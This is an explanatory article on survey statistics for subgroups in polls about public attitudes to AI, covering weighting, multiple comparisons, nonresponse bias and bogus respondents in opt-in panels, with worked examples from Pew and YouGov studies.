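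None of this explains why opinion in that age group changed. Changes in survey method, as well as sampling error, can move a trend. Between 2023 and 2026 Pew added telephone interviews, changed the firm that runs its surveys and began weighting to the 2024 presidential vote. Any of these could shift a group by a point or two, but they seem unlikely to explain a 12-point fall in one age group when the next one up, the over-65s, barely changed (61% to 59%).

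### When the same people answer twice

The margins above treat each year's survey as a fresh sample, but Pew draws them all from one panel. Many people answer in more than one year, and their answers are related: someone who was worried about AI in 2025 was probably still worried in 2026. Part of the luck of the draw is therefore the same in both surveys and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. For two surveys of equal size,

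margin of the change = √(margin₁² + margin₂²) × √(1 − r × P)

where P is the share of respondents who answered both times and r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If half the under-30s answered in both 2025 and 2026, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin for last year's rise would shrink from 6.3 to about 5.5 points. Those two inputs are assumptions, as the article reports neither.

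The overlap between years is probably large, though. When Pew invited its entire panel in 2021, only 9% of respondents were under 30. In June 2025 it invited 5,737 people, and 15% of respondents were under 30. That was roughly half the panel, which had at least 10,541 members, judging by Pew's methodology note for another survey that summer. Pew must therefore have invited a much larger proportion of its young panelists than of its older ones, so it is likely to invite the same young people year after year. The overlap between 2021 and 2023 was also high across all ages, because Pew invited everyone both times and about 9,900 of the 12,932 panelists in 2023 came from recruitment rounds that had finished before the 2021 survey.

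Treating the surveys as independent is therefore cautious, and the real margins of error for these trends are probably somewhat narrower than the ones calculated here. Comparing years also cancels any constant bias. If the panel always attracts people who worry slightly more than the public does, every year's figure is too high by about the same amount, but the change between years is still roughly right.

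A pollster can go further and analyse only the people who answered both times. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024) does this for two of that year's surveys, listing separate margins of error for people who answered both. The change is the share who moved towards concern minus the share who moved away from it, and only these switchers add uncertainty. Suppose an effective sample of 500 people answered twice, and 15% became more concerned than excited while 7% stopped being so. The net rise would be 8 points with a margin of error of 4, compared with more than 6 for two separate samples of 500.

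The drawbacks are that fewer people qualify and that those who stay in a panel may differ from those who leave. Answering questions about AI every few months might also change what people think. Panelists also grow out of age groups, so someone who was 27 in 2021 no longer counts as under 30 in 2026.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

A test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when no real difference exists. If a pollster runs 20 independent tests and no real difference exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

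A single column of a crosstab can contain 20 tests. Gottfried and colleagues split views on AI's effect on society by sex, four ethnic groups, four age groups, three income levels, two party groups and three levels of awareness of AI. Comparing every pair within each characteristic takes 20 tests (1 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 3). The chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 55%, which is lower than for 20 independent tests because the comparisons overlap. The under-30s, for example, appear in three of the age comparisons. Across the whole report the chance is higher, because this table has four columns of answers and there are many other tables.

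The simplest way to correct for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the margins of error grow by about half. The 9-point gap between under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 then has a margin of ±7.7 points, so it is still statistically significant.

Pew's six-year series on concern is a harder case. Four age groups and 15 possible pairs of years make 60 comparisons, and a reader looking for something interesting will glance at all of them. The correction then widens each margin by 70%:

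| Change in "more concerned than excited" | Estimate (points) | Ordinary margin | Margin corrected for 60 tests | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, 2021 to 2026 | +24 | ±6.9 | ±11.7 | Yes |
| Under 30, 2024 to 2026 | +16 | ±6.4 | ±10.9 | Yes |
| Under 30, 2025 to 2026 | +8 | ±6.3 | ±10.7 | No |
| Ages 50–64, 2023 to 2026 | −12 | ±4.5 | ±7.6 | Yes |

Dismissing last year's rise on this basis would be too harsh. Comparing the newest survey with the one before is an obvious choice, and nobody had to search 60 pairs to find it. If the relevant family is the four age groups' changes over the last year, the p-value has to be below 0.0125, and the rise's p-value is almost exactly that. Whether the rise counts as significant therefore depends on how many comparisons the analyst had in mind, which outsiders can't observe. This is one good reason for pollsters to choose their main comparisons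 before they see the data.

The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. If a survey is large enough to detect a certain gap 80% of the time without correction, correcting for 20 tests lowers that chance to about 41%. A pollster who corrects every comparison will publish few false differences but miss most of the modest real ones.

### Small groups exaggerate

Differences that pass a significance threshold also tend to be exaggerated, and correcting for multiple comparisons makes this worse because it raises the threshold. In a poll of 1,000 adults, 150 of them under 30, with a design effect of 1.4, the gap between the under-30s and everyone else has a margin of error of 10.3 points, so no smaller gap can count as significant. If the true gap is 4 points, any significant result will show a gap more than two and a half times that size.

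Gelman and John Carlin (2014) popularised the names for two errors that result, which Gelman had already used in earlier work. A type M error (M for magnitude) is an exaggerated estimate, and a type S error (S for sign) is an estimate in the wrong direction. Both can be calculated for a given true gap and standard error. In the imaginary poll, the standard error is 5.2 points:

| True gap (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap (points) | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
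|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 12 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% | 13 | 3% |
| 8 | 33% | 14 | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 82% | 17 | almost none |

In this poll, statistically significant age gaps average between 12 and 17 points, whether the true gap is 2 points or 15. A journalist who reports only the significant gaps will therefore tell readers that the age gap in attitudes to AI is large, even if it is only 2 points. In that case, one in seven of these stories will also name the wrong age group as more worried.

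The filter for significant results is weaker in tracking surveys like Pew's, which publish their figures every year whether or not they changed. It applies when someone later picks which figures to report. If the true rise among under-30s last year had been 4 points, the result would have been significant only if the sample happened to show a rise of at least 6.3 points. A reader who saw the 8-point rise because it was newsworthy should expect the true rise to be somewhat smaller.

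### Differences between differences

Many of the most interesting claims about groups are about how a gap varies with something else, such as whether the gender gap in AI attitudes is wider among the young than among the old. Statisticians call this an interaction, and comparing the change among under-30s with the change among people aged 30 to 49 also tested for one. Gelman has argued since 2018 that an interaction half the size of the main effect takes sixteen times the sample to estimate equally well.

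In Pew's February survey, 43% of women expected AI to harm society, compared with 36% of men, a gap of 7 points.

1. A simple random sample of 1,600 people, half of them women, estimates the gap between the sexes with a standard error of 2.5 points. A 7-point gap is 2.8 standard errors, and the survey has an 80% chance of detecting it.
2. To see whether the gap depends on age, split the sample into an older and a younger half. Each half has 800 people, and subtracting one half's gender gap from the other's gives a standard error of 5 points, which is twice as large.
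3. If the gender gap differs by 3.5 points between the halves, the interaction is half the size of the main effect and has twice the standard error, so it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. The chance of detecting it is about 11%.
4. To get back to 2.8 standard errors, the standard error must fall to a quarter of its size. Since it shrinks with the square root of the sample, that takes 16 times as many people, or 25,600.

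This example uses equal halves, which is the best case. Under-30s are only a fifth of adults, so comparing their gender gap with everyone else's would take 25 times the sample, or 40,000 people.

The factor of sixteen depends on the guess that interactions are about half as large as main effects. If they are equally large, the factor is four. Sometimes an interaction is much larger than the main effect. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. It rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 among Republicans. The parties therefore moved 29 points relative to each other, nearly six times the overall change, which a survey of Pew's size can easily measure. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 and the rise among under-30s are similar. Ordinary samples are large enough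 to detect opposite movements of this kind, but usually not to show that a trend is only stronger in one group than in another.

Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that researchers don't usually need the standard corrections for multiple comparisons if they estimate all the groups together with partial pooling, which pulls each group's figure towards the figures for similar groups. A Bonferroni correction only widens the intervals around the estimates, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, especially where the data are thin. This shrinks chance differences between small groups, which reduces both false alarms and exaggeration, but barely changes large differences backed by many interviews.

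Unlike the Bonferroni correction, partial pooling does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and a regulator or a court may want that guarantee. It also adjusts only for comparisons inside the model. If a pollster fits a separate model for each of 40 questions and publishes the most striking result, none of the models accounts for that selection. And if one group really is unlike the rest, as people aged 50 to 64 were in Pew's trend, a model that assumes the groups are alike will understate the difference, especially when the group is small.

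## What weighting corrects within a group, and what it leaves

The margins and tests described so far assume that, after weighting, the people in a group who answered resemble the rest of that group. Pollsters usually weight a sample to match the country as a whole, which doesn't ensure that each group within it is representative. A sample can have the right share of young people and the right share of graduates while far too many of its young people are graduates.

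### Raking, step by step

Most pollsters weight by raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. They adjust the weights to match one population total, then the next, and go round again until every total fits. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 adults, and young people without a degree rarely answer. In this invented example, graduates and non-graduates also hold different views:

| Group | Interviews | True number per 1,000 adults | Expect AI to do harm |
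|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, degree | 80 | 50 | 35% |
| Under 30, no degree | 40 | 150 | 55% |
| 30 and over, degree | 320 | 300 | 30% |
| 30 and over, no degree | 560 | 500 | 40% |

The sample contains 120 under-30s instead of 200, and 400 graduates instead of 350. To rake it on age and education, the pollster takes these steps:

1. Give each under-30 a weight of 200/120, or 1.67, and everyone else 800/880, or 0.91. The age totals are now right, but the weighted number of graduates has risen to 424.
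2. Multiply each graduate's weight by 350/424 and each non-graduate's by 650/576. The education totals are now right, but the under-30s have slipped from 200 to 185.
3. Repeat both adjustments. After a second round the under-30s count for 199 people, and after a few more rounds both sets of totals fit.

The raked sample has exactly 200 under-30s and 350 graduates. But 59% of those under-30s (118 of 200) are graduates, when the true share is 25%. Raking multiplies the weights of a whole age group or a whole education group at once, so it can't change how age and education are related. The ratio of graduates to non-graduates is 3.5 times as high among under-30s as among older people, both in the interviews and after raking. In the population, the ratio is lower among under-30s than among older people.

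The repair is to weight on the combination, so that each of the four groups matches its own population count. A young non-graduate then gets a weight of 150/40, or 3.75, and a young graduate 50/80, or 0.63. (Models for small groups use the same step, called poststratification.) The results are:

| | Unweighted | Raked on age and education | Weighted on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates among under-30s | 67% | 59% | 25% |
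| Under-30s who expect harm | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Adults 30 and over who expect harm | 36% | 37% | 36% |
| All adults who expect harm | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| Margin for under-30s (points) | ±8.9 | ±9.1 | ±11.9 |

The last column matches the true figures because the example assumes that respondents in each of the four groups answer as the rest of that group would. Raking brings the overall result within a point of the true figure, but it leaves the under-30 figure 7 points too low and shrinks the age gap from 14 points to 6. The corrected under-30 figure has a wider margin of error than the raked one because it depends heavily on 40 people.

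The size of this error depends on how far opinion differs between the groups that raking leaves in the wrong proportions. Here the share of graduates in the young sample is 34 points too high, and graduates' views differ from non-graduates' by 20 points, so the result for young people is off by about 7 points (34% of 20). Real gaps in views of AI are often smaller. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 42% of middle-income adults and 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to harm society. With a 9-point gap like that, the same 34-point excess would shift the result by about 3 points.

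### Which combinations pollsters match

The Pew Research Center (2026) weighted that survey to 16 targets, nine of which combine two traits, including age by sex, age by education, race by age, race by education and party by age. Polls with fewer targets often match each trait separately. Public First, a British research firm, polled 2,052 US adults on AI around early 2023 and raked the results to four targets. Only one of them, age by sex, combines personal traits. Neither CBS News nor AIPI mentions any combination in the descriptions of their 2026 polls.

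| Target | Pew | CBS News | AIPI | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age by sex | Combined | Separate | Separate | Combined |
| Age by education | Combined | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Race by age | Combined | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Party or vote | Party by age and by race, plus 2024 vote | 2024 vote | 2024 vote | None |
| Place | Region by metropolitan status | None listed | None listed | State |
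| Internet use, religion, volunteering | Yes | None listed | None listed | None |

Some non-commercial polls also list only a few weighting targets. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveys a randomly recruited panel, lists age, sex, race, education and region. A pollster may match combinations of targets without saying so, but a reader who sees only separate targets can't assume that the young people in the sample have the right mix of education, race or party.

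Pew's weighting gives under-30s the right mix of education and the right mix of party, but not necessarily the right number of young Republicans without a degree, because that group combines three traits. Crossing four age groups, three education levels, two sexes, four ethnic groups and three party groups would produce 288 cells. They would hold about 18 of Pew's 5,119 respondents each on average, and some would be empty. Raking on pairs of traits is a compromise that keeps the cells large enough to use.

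The party targets are also less reliable than the census ones, because Pew takes them from its own annual reference survey, which has sampling error and is itself weighted. The Pew Research Center (2026) rakes the 2026 edition to age by education, with three bands for each, so even this benchmark matches the population only in broad groups.

### Trimming and oversampling

A few respondents with very large weights can swing a group's result, so pollsters often cap the weights, which they call trimming. Pew trims at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which affects about 51 people at each end in a survey of 5,119. Trimming narrows the margin of error but adds some bias, since the people with the largest weights are the kinds of people the sample has too few of. In the invented survey, Pew's rule would change nothing, because 40 of the 1,000 respondents share the highest weight. A cap of 2 would narrow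 the margin for under-30s from ±11.9 points to ±10.4, but also lower their figure from 50% to 47%, back towards the raked result.

Weights also have to undo an oversample, such as Pew's extra interviews with Asian adults. If Pew invited all of its Asian panelists but only half of the others, each of the others would need twice the weight. Asian adults supplied 11% of the interviews but are about 6% of the adult population, so without this adjustment they would count nearly double. Because they are more positive about AI than other groups, this would raise the share of all adults who expect AI to have a positive impact on society, but by less than a percentage point.

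An oversample makes a group's figure more precise, but the figure may still not cover the whole group. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, report that 70% of Asian adults use chatbots, against 49% of all adults. According to a footnote to each table, the Asian estimates are "representative of English speakers only". Pew interviews in English and Spanish, so an adult who speaks only Korean or Vietnamese can't take part. Pew's weights give its Asian respondents the right share of immigrants, but those immigrants all speak English well enough to complete a survey, and they stand in for those who don't.

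Suppose one in five Asian adults can't take part in English, and 40% of that group use chatbots. The true figure for all Asian adults would then be 64% instead of the reported 70%, a bigger error than the published margin of ±5.6 points. Both inputs are guesses that the survey can't test. The safest course is to write "English-speaking Asian adults" wherever the number appears.

### People who do not answer

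No weight corrects for a difference between people who answer and people who don't if the two match on every trait that the pollster weights. The resulting error is easy to write down:

bias = share who did not answer × (figure among those who answered − figure among those who did not)

If the cumulative response rate is 3%, then 97% did not answer, so almost the whole difference between those who answered and those who did not ends up in the result.

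A very small difference in willingness to respond can bias a subgroup result. Suppose half of young non-graduates expect AI to do harm. If 3.3% of those who expect harm respond, and 2.7% of those who don't, the group's response rate is 3%, but 55% of its respondents will expect harm. Weighting on age and education doesn't correct this error, because everyone in the group is in the same age and education categories.

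Most people who ignore Pew's letter are turning down a general panel rather than a survey about AI, so an error like this should be less likely. A trait that affects both decisions, such as distrust of institutions, could still cause it. Pew weights on volunteering and on how often people use the internet partly to counter this.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an unweighted percentage:

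error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population, n is the number who answered, and σ measures how divided the population is (0.5 when opinion splits evenly). ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. When everyone in a random sample answers, ρ is zero on average. In the example of young non-graduates, the square root is about 5.7, so a correlation of 0.018 produces the whole 5-point error.

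Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US election, using a large survey in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. The correlation between voting for Trump and reporting a choice was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of all eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a true random sample of about 400. With a sampling fraction of 0.01, the equivalent random sample is (0.01 / 0.99) / 0.005², or 404. The formula also works for a subgroup, with N and n counted within it. Merging several surveys to get more interviews with a small group therefore reduces its sampling error but leaves the error from this correlation roughly unchanged.

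### Very large surveys that were wrong

COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to check surveys against official records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with counts of first doses from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention:

| Survey | Answers | Recruited through | Weighted on | Error by mid-May 2021 |
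|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | Age, sex, state and some Facebook data | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text and email | Education and race, each by age, sex and state, plus household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Letters to random addresses | Age by sex, race, education, region, income and others | 4 points |

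In April 2021, the Delphi-Facebook estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its weights left out education, and people without a four-year degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points.

The Household Pulse result gives more reason to doubt that better weighting will solve the problem. The survey's weighting targets combined more traits than Pew's do, and the weighted sample matched the population on education and race, but the estimate was still 14 points too high. The Census Bureau could contact only the 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address, and most of the people it contacted did not reply.

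To separate the effect of recruitment from that of weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and sex. The error grew by only 1 point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high at the time. Recruitment therefore explained most of the gap between the two surveys. But small surveys aren't automatically better. Two of the three other small or medium online surveys they examined also missed the benchmark.

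The errors also distorted comparisons between states and over time, which people often expect to be reliable even when the levels are wrong. In March 2021, the ranking of states by vaccination rate in each large survey correlated only weakly with the official ranking (0.31 and 0.26). By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74. Both surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A constant bias would cancel out of a trend, but the bias can grow even when the same kinds of people answer every week, if the behaviour being measured spreads faster among them than among everyone else.

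*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, objects that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose, and that the data defect correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias. Some people may have misreported their vaccination, for example, and because Bradley and colleagues calculate the correlation from the total error, it would count that misreporting as sampling bias. The objection bears more on the cause of the errors than on their size, since the estimates were 14 and 17 points from the official count whatever the cause.

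The Axios-Ipsos result is encouraging for AI surveys because Ipsos drew that sample from KnowledgePanel, which it also used for the April 2026 poll on AI. But the result covers only one question in 2021, and a panel that represents people well on vaccination may not represent them as well on technology.

### How far the true error exceeds the stated one

Election results provide another check, with many more cases. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) covers 4,221 polls taken in the last three weeks before 608 state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied, in line with Morris's comparison. Intervals meant to contain the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

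Part of the excess error comes from pollsters who leave the design effect out of their margins of error. Including it would widen the margins of some leading polls by about 30%, so the margins of a pollster that already includes it, as Pew does, should understate the actual error by less than a factor of two.

Polls of the same election missed in the same direction by about 2 points on average, probably because they failed to reach the same people and made the same guesses about turnout. Averaging several polls does not remove this shared error.

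Doubling the margin is a poor rule for subgroups, because bias doesn't shrink or grow with sample size. Under a post on Gelman's blog, *Survey Statistics* (2026), a reader made this objection, and Gelman, one of the four researchers behind the election study, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary and not a general principle. It makes more sense to add a typical bias to the sampling error by squaring both, as with the margin of a gap. For Pew's February groups this gives:

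| Group | Published margin | With a typical bias of 2 points | With a typical bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | ±1.6 | ±4.2 | ±9.9 |
| Ages 18–29 | ±4.3 | ±5.8 | ±10.7 |
| Asian adults | ±5.6 | ±6.8 | ±11.3 |
| Heard nothing about AI | ±10.0 | ±10.7 | ±14.0 |

A bias of 2 points more than doubles the uncertainty of the overall result but barely changes it for the smallest group, where most of the uncertainty is sampling error. But as the raking example showed, the bias within a group may well be larger than the national bias, so the last column is plausible for groups that the weights don't match to the population on other traits.

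Nobody knows which column applies to attitudes to AI, because no official count of opinions exists. Election polls are an imperfect guide because they also have to predict who will vote. Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* weighted nine of Pew's 2020 surveys in two ways, once to match Biden's actual lead of 4.4 points and once to give him a false lead of 12. It also tilted the party balance among non-voters. Across 48 questions on issues such as immigration and health care, the answers differed between the two versions by less than 1 point on average and by 3 points at most.

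Estimates of views on AI should move even less, because the parties differ so little on AI. In February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm society. A sample with 4 points too many Democrats and 4 too few Republicans would overstate the national figure by about a quarter of a point.

The simulation tests only the effect of having the wrong mix of party supporters. It assumes that Republicans who answer hold the same views as Republicans who don't, an assumption the vaccine surveys cast doubt on. Pew's researchers acknowledge this and name distrust as a trait that might both keep people out of surveys and affect their answers. Questions about trust in those who build and regulate AI are therefore the most vulnerable to this error. If distrustful people are less likely to answer, then the 67% of adults with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI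 and the 59% with little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly are both too low.

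## Online volunteers who are not who they say they are

Weighting depends on respondents describing themselves truthfully. A pollster who gives under-30s extra weight, for example, has to trust that the people who ticked "18 to 29" are that age. But some volunteers on opt-in panels answer without regard to the truth so that they can finish quickly and collect the reward. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. They make up a small share of most samples but are concentrated in particular groups, so a poll that is roughly right about the whole country can still be badly wrong about young people.

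### What bogus respondents answer

In spring 2019, Pew collected more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Three were opt-in panels or marketplaces, one was a website where people do small paid tasks, and two were panels recruited by post from random addresses. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, counted an interview as bogus if the person took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything.

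By that definition, 7% of the interviews from the task website were bogus, compared with 4% to 6% of those from the opt-in panels and 1% of those from each randomly recruited panel.

These people lean towards positive answers, so they bias results instead of mostly adding noise, as random answers would. Among them, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84% approved of the health care law he had tried to repeal. Some wrote "Great product" or something similar, whatever the question. Removing all of these people lowered the share of opt-in panelists who thought the country was heading in the right direction by about 2 points, which is too little to matter in most single polls.

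The standard checks missed most of the bogus respondents. About 84% passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver" from a list, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

Bogus respondents affect subgroup results more than overall results. Across the six sources, about 2,540 of 62,600 interviews, or 4%, were bogus. Among the bogus respondents, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Those percentages imply that about 12% of the people who called themselves Hispanic were bogus, three times the overall rate. The calculation includes the two random panels, so the share in the opt-in samples alone was probably higher.

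### Why they claim to be young or Hispanic

Market researchers and pollsters often need more young and Hispanic respondents than they can easily find. Many surveys begin with screening questions, and people who don't qualify earn little or nothing. Someone who answers for the money therefore has a reason to claim to belong to a group that researchers are looking for.

This explanation is plausible, but Pew hasn't proved it. The design of the questions may also contribute. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes. In one Pew study, respondents chose their year of birth from a menu with the most recent years at the top, so claiming to be 70 took more scrolling than claiming to be 20.

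Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, measured how much less accurate opt-in samples are than randomly recruited ones. In the summer of 2021, Pew surveyed 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples in the same way and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

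For 25 of the benchmarks, Pew could also check the figures for separate groups. On these the opt-in samples were off by 6.4 points for adults as a whole, and by much more for two groups:

| Group | Average error, opt-in (points) | Average error, random panels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Ages 30–64 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 65 and over | 2.6 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Hispanic | 10.8 | 3.6 |
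| Black | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| White | 5.8 | 1.7 to 2.6 |

In opt-in samples, the errors for young and Hispanic adults were nearly twice the overall error. For people aged 65 and over, these samples were almost as accurate as random ones, probably because hardly any bogus respondents claimed to be that old.

Large errors can occur even when people answer truthfully, for example if an opt-in panel attracts unusually many young people who really do receive food stamps. To check for false answers, the Pew Research Center counted how many of four government benefits, including Social Security and workers' compensation, each person claimed to have received in the past year. Official data show that 0.1% of adults received three or four of them. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of respondents claimed to have done so, as did 15% to 18% of those who said they were under 30. Recruitment could not plausibly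 find so many members of such a small group, so false answers are a much more likely explanation. On average, 15% of the under-30s and 19% of the Hispanic respondents in these samples also said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels.

In February 2022, the Pew Research Center ran a more direct test, asking opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of non-Hispanic respondents. The true share rounds to zero. Weighting can't fix this, because it would match the share of self-declared young people to the census but leave the impostors among them.

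### One in five young Americans

In December 2023, *The Economist* reported a YouGov poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". News outlets around the world repeated the figure. Bogus respondents distort results most when an opinion is rare and they often claim to belong to the group being measured, and both were true here.

In January 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel the same question, with the same wording and format. Among under-30s, 3% agreed, the same as in every other age group. The YouGov poll had also found that 48% of young adults thought abortion should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, while Pew found 23%.

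Pew's researchers added that they would not have chosen that wording. People with no opinion tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and "myth" is ambiguous. But both polls had these faults, so the wording can't explain the difference between 20% and 3%.

Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark for *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* that the team had relaxed its quality checks for under-30s to get enough of them, and that about half should have been excluded. If 3% of the valid half agreed, 37% of the other half would have to agree to produce the published 20%, which is plausible for people who don't read the question. YouGov has since tightened its checks. *The Economist* added a note about Pew's study to its article but left the text unchanged.

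A similar failure came to light in March 2026. YouGov had surveyed more than 13,000 people in 2024 for the Bible Society, a British charity, which used the results to announce a revival of churchgoing. The results appeared to show that monthly attendance among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4% to 16% in six years, according to The Daily Declaration. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that the Bible Society withdrew its report after YouGov found fraudulent responses, concentrated in the groups that the survey had emphasised. According to a review, human error had left key quality controls switched off.

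That survey set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get the right mix of young people, but the quotas made the problem worse. YouGov now says that fraudulent respondents tend to have a bigger impact in groups that are harder to reach. When the genuine volunteers from a scarce group run out, its quota keeps the survey open to anyone who claims to belong to it.

### The defence of opt-in samples

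Many researchers think critics draw too broad a lesson from such cases. *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, by the political scientist John Sides (2024), points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov, which Sides uses for research, does better than most opt-in firms. On this view, readers should judge each finding separately and be wary when it depends on a small group and a controversial question.

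Rivers also told Undark that when only about 2% of people respond, "a little bit of randomness at the initial stage" doesn't make a probability sample. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the industry should stop treating random selection as a guarantee of quality. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both probability and non-probability samples.

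Pew's own data support part of this. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join these panels are unusually civic-minded, whereas two of the three opt-in samples came within a point. Courtney Kennedy, who runs Pew's methods research, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 that the two kinds of poll can give similar results when they measure what all adults think about something like the president's performance. Kennedy makes exceptions for estimates about young adults and rare behaviours.

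The two sides therefore agree about the cases that matter most for subgroup results. They disagree mainly about whether good screening can make opt-in samples reliable, and the best recent evidence on that is mixed.

### Screening them out

In November 2024 Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents and compared three ways of removing the bogus ones afterwards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, describes them:

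- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. Among the claims were using a social network that doesn't exist (6%), receiving payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920 (9%) and visiting the International Space Station (10%). Pew removed anyone who said yes to at least one of four such questions.
- A commercial prescreening service put a few questions to people before the survey and checked their devices and locations.
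- Voter-file matching kept only people who gave a name and address that Pew could find in a national database of voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
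| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. Nearly half of them declined to give the details needed for matching, and these were mostly genuine people who wanted privacy. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to share.

The test that makes trap questions look almost perfect is circular, because removing people who say yes to absurd questions is bound to remove people who say yes to everything. In a less circular test, the Pew Research Center asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay and showed the two answers in a random order. Careful respondents should give the same answers either way. Among supposed under-30s, the order shifted the result by 15 points before screening, and trap questions reduced that only to 7 points. AIPI weights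 its polls of likely voters partly on attention checks, but does not say whether they resemble the "Silver" question, which most bogus respondents passed, or the more effective questions about impossible experiences.

The last row of the table shows why an accurate total doesn't mean that the subgroup figures are accurate. The unscreened sample had Harris and Trump tied at 48%, close to the true result of 48% for Harris and 50% for Trump. The screened samples were further off. Genuine volunteers leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus respondents happened to cancel out that error because they tended to say they had backed Trump. The errors can't be expected to cancel out among young or Hispanic voters, where the mix of genuine and bogus respondents is different.

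### Rare answers about AI

The damage that bogus respondents do to a figure depends on how common the true answer is. If b is the share of a group that is bogus, f the share of them who give a particular answer and t the share of genuine respondents who give it, the survey will show

observed share = b × f + (1 − b) × t

Suppose that 80% of bogus respondents say yes, which is close to the approval rates that Kennedy and colleagues found. The table uses a low level of contamination and the 15% of opt-in under-30s who said yes to nearly everything in Pew's 2021 survey:

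| True share | Survey shows, 5% bogus | Survey shows, 15% bogus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a rare experience) | 5% | 13% |
| 12% (an uncommon one) | 15% | 22% |
| 48% (a common opinion) | 50% | 53% |

Bogus respondents can make a rare experience look thirteen times as common as it is, but they shift the measured share holding a common opinion by only a few points, less than the margin of error in most subgroups. Many of the AI questions that attract most interest are about rare experiences, such as losing a job to AI, relying on a chatbot for companionship or falling in love with one. In Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, 12% of US teenagers report getting emotional support from chatbots. A contaminated poll of young people could put the figure at 22% without anyone noticing, because 22% is also plausible.

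Bogus respondents also create false differences between groups. If they make up 15% of respondents who say they are under 30 and almost none of those who say they are over 65, an experience that is equally rare at every age could show up as 13% in the younger group and 1% in the older one. That gap could then be misreported as evidence that AI is transforming young people's lives.

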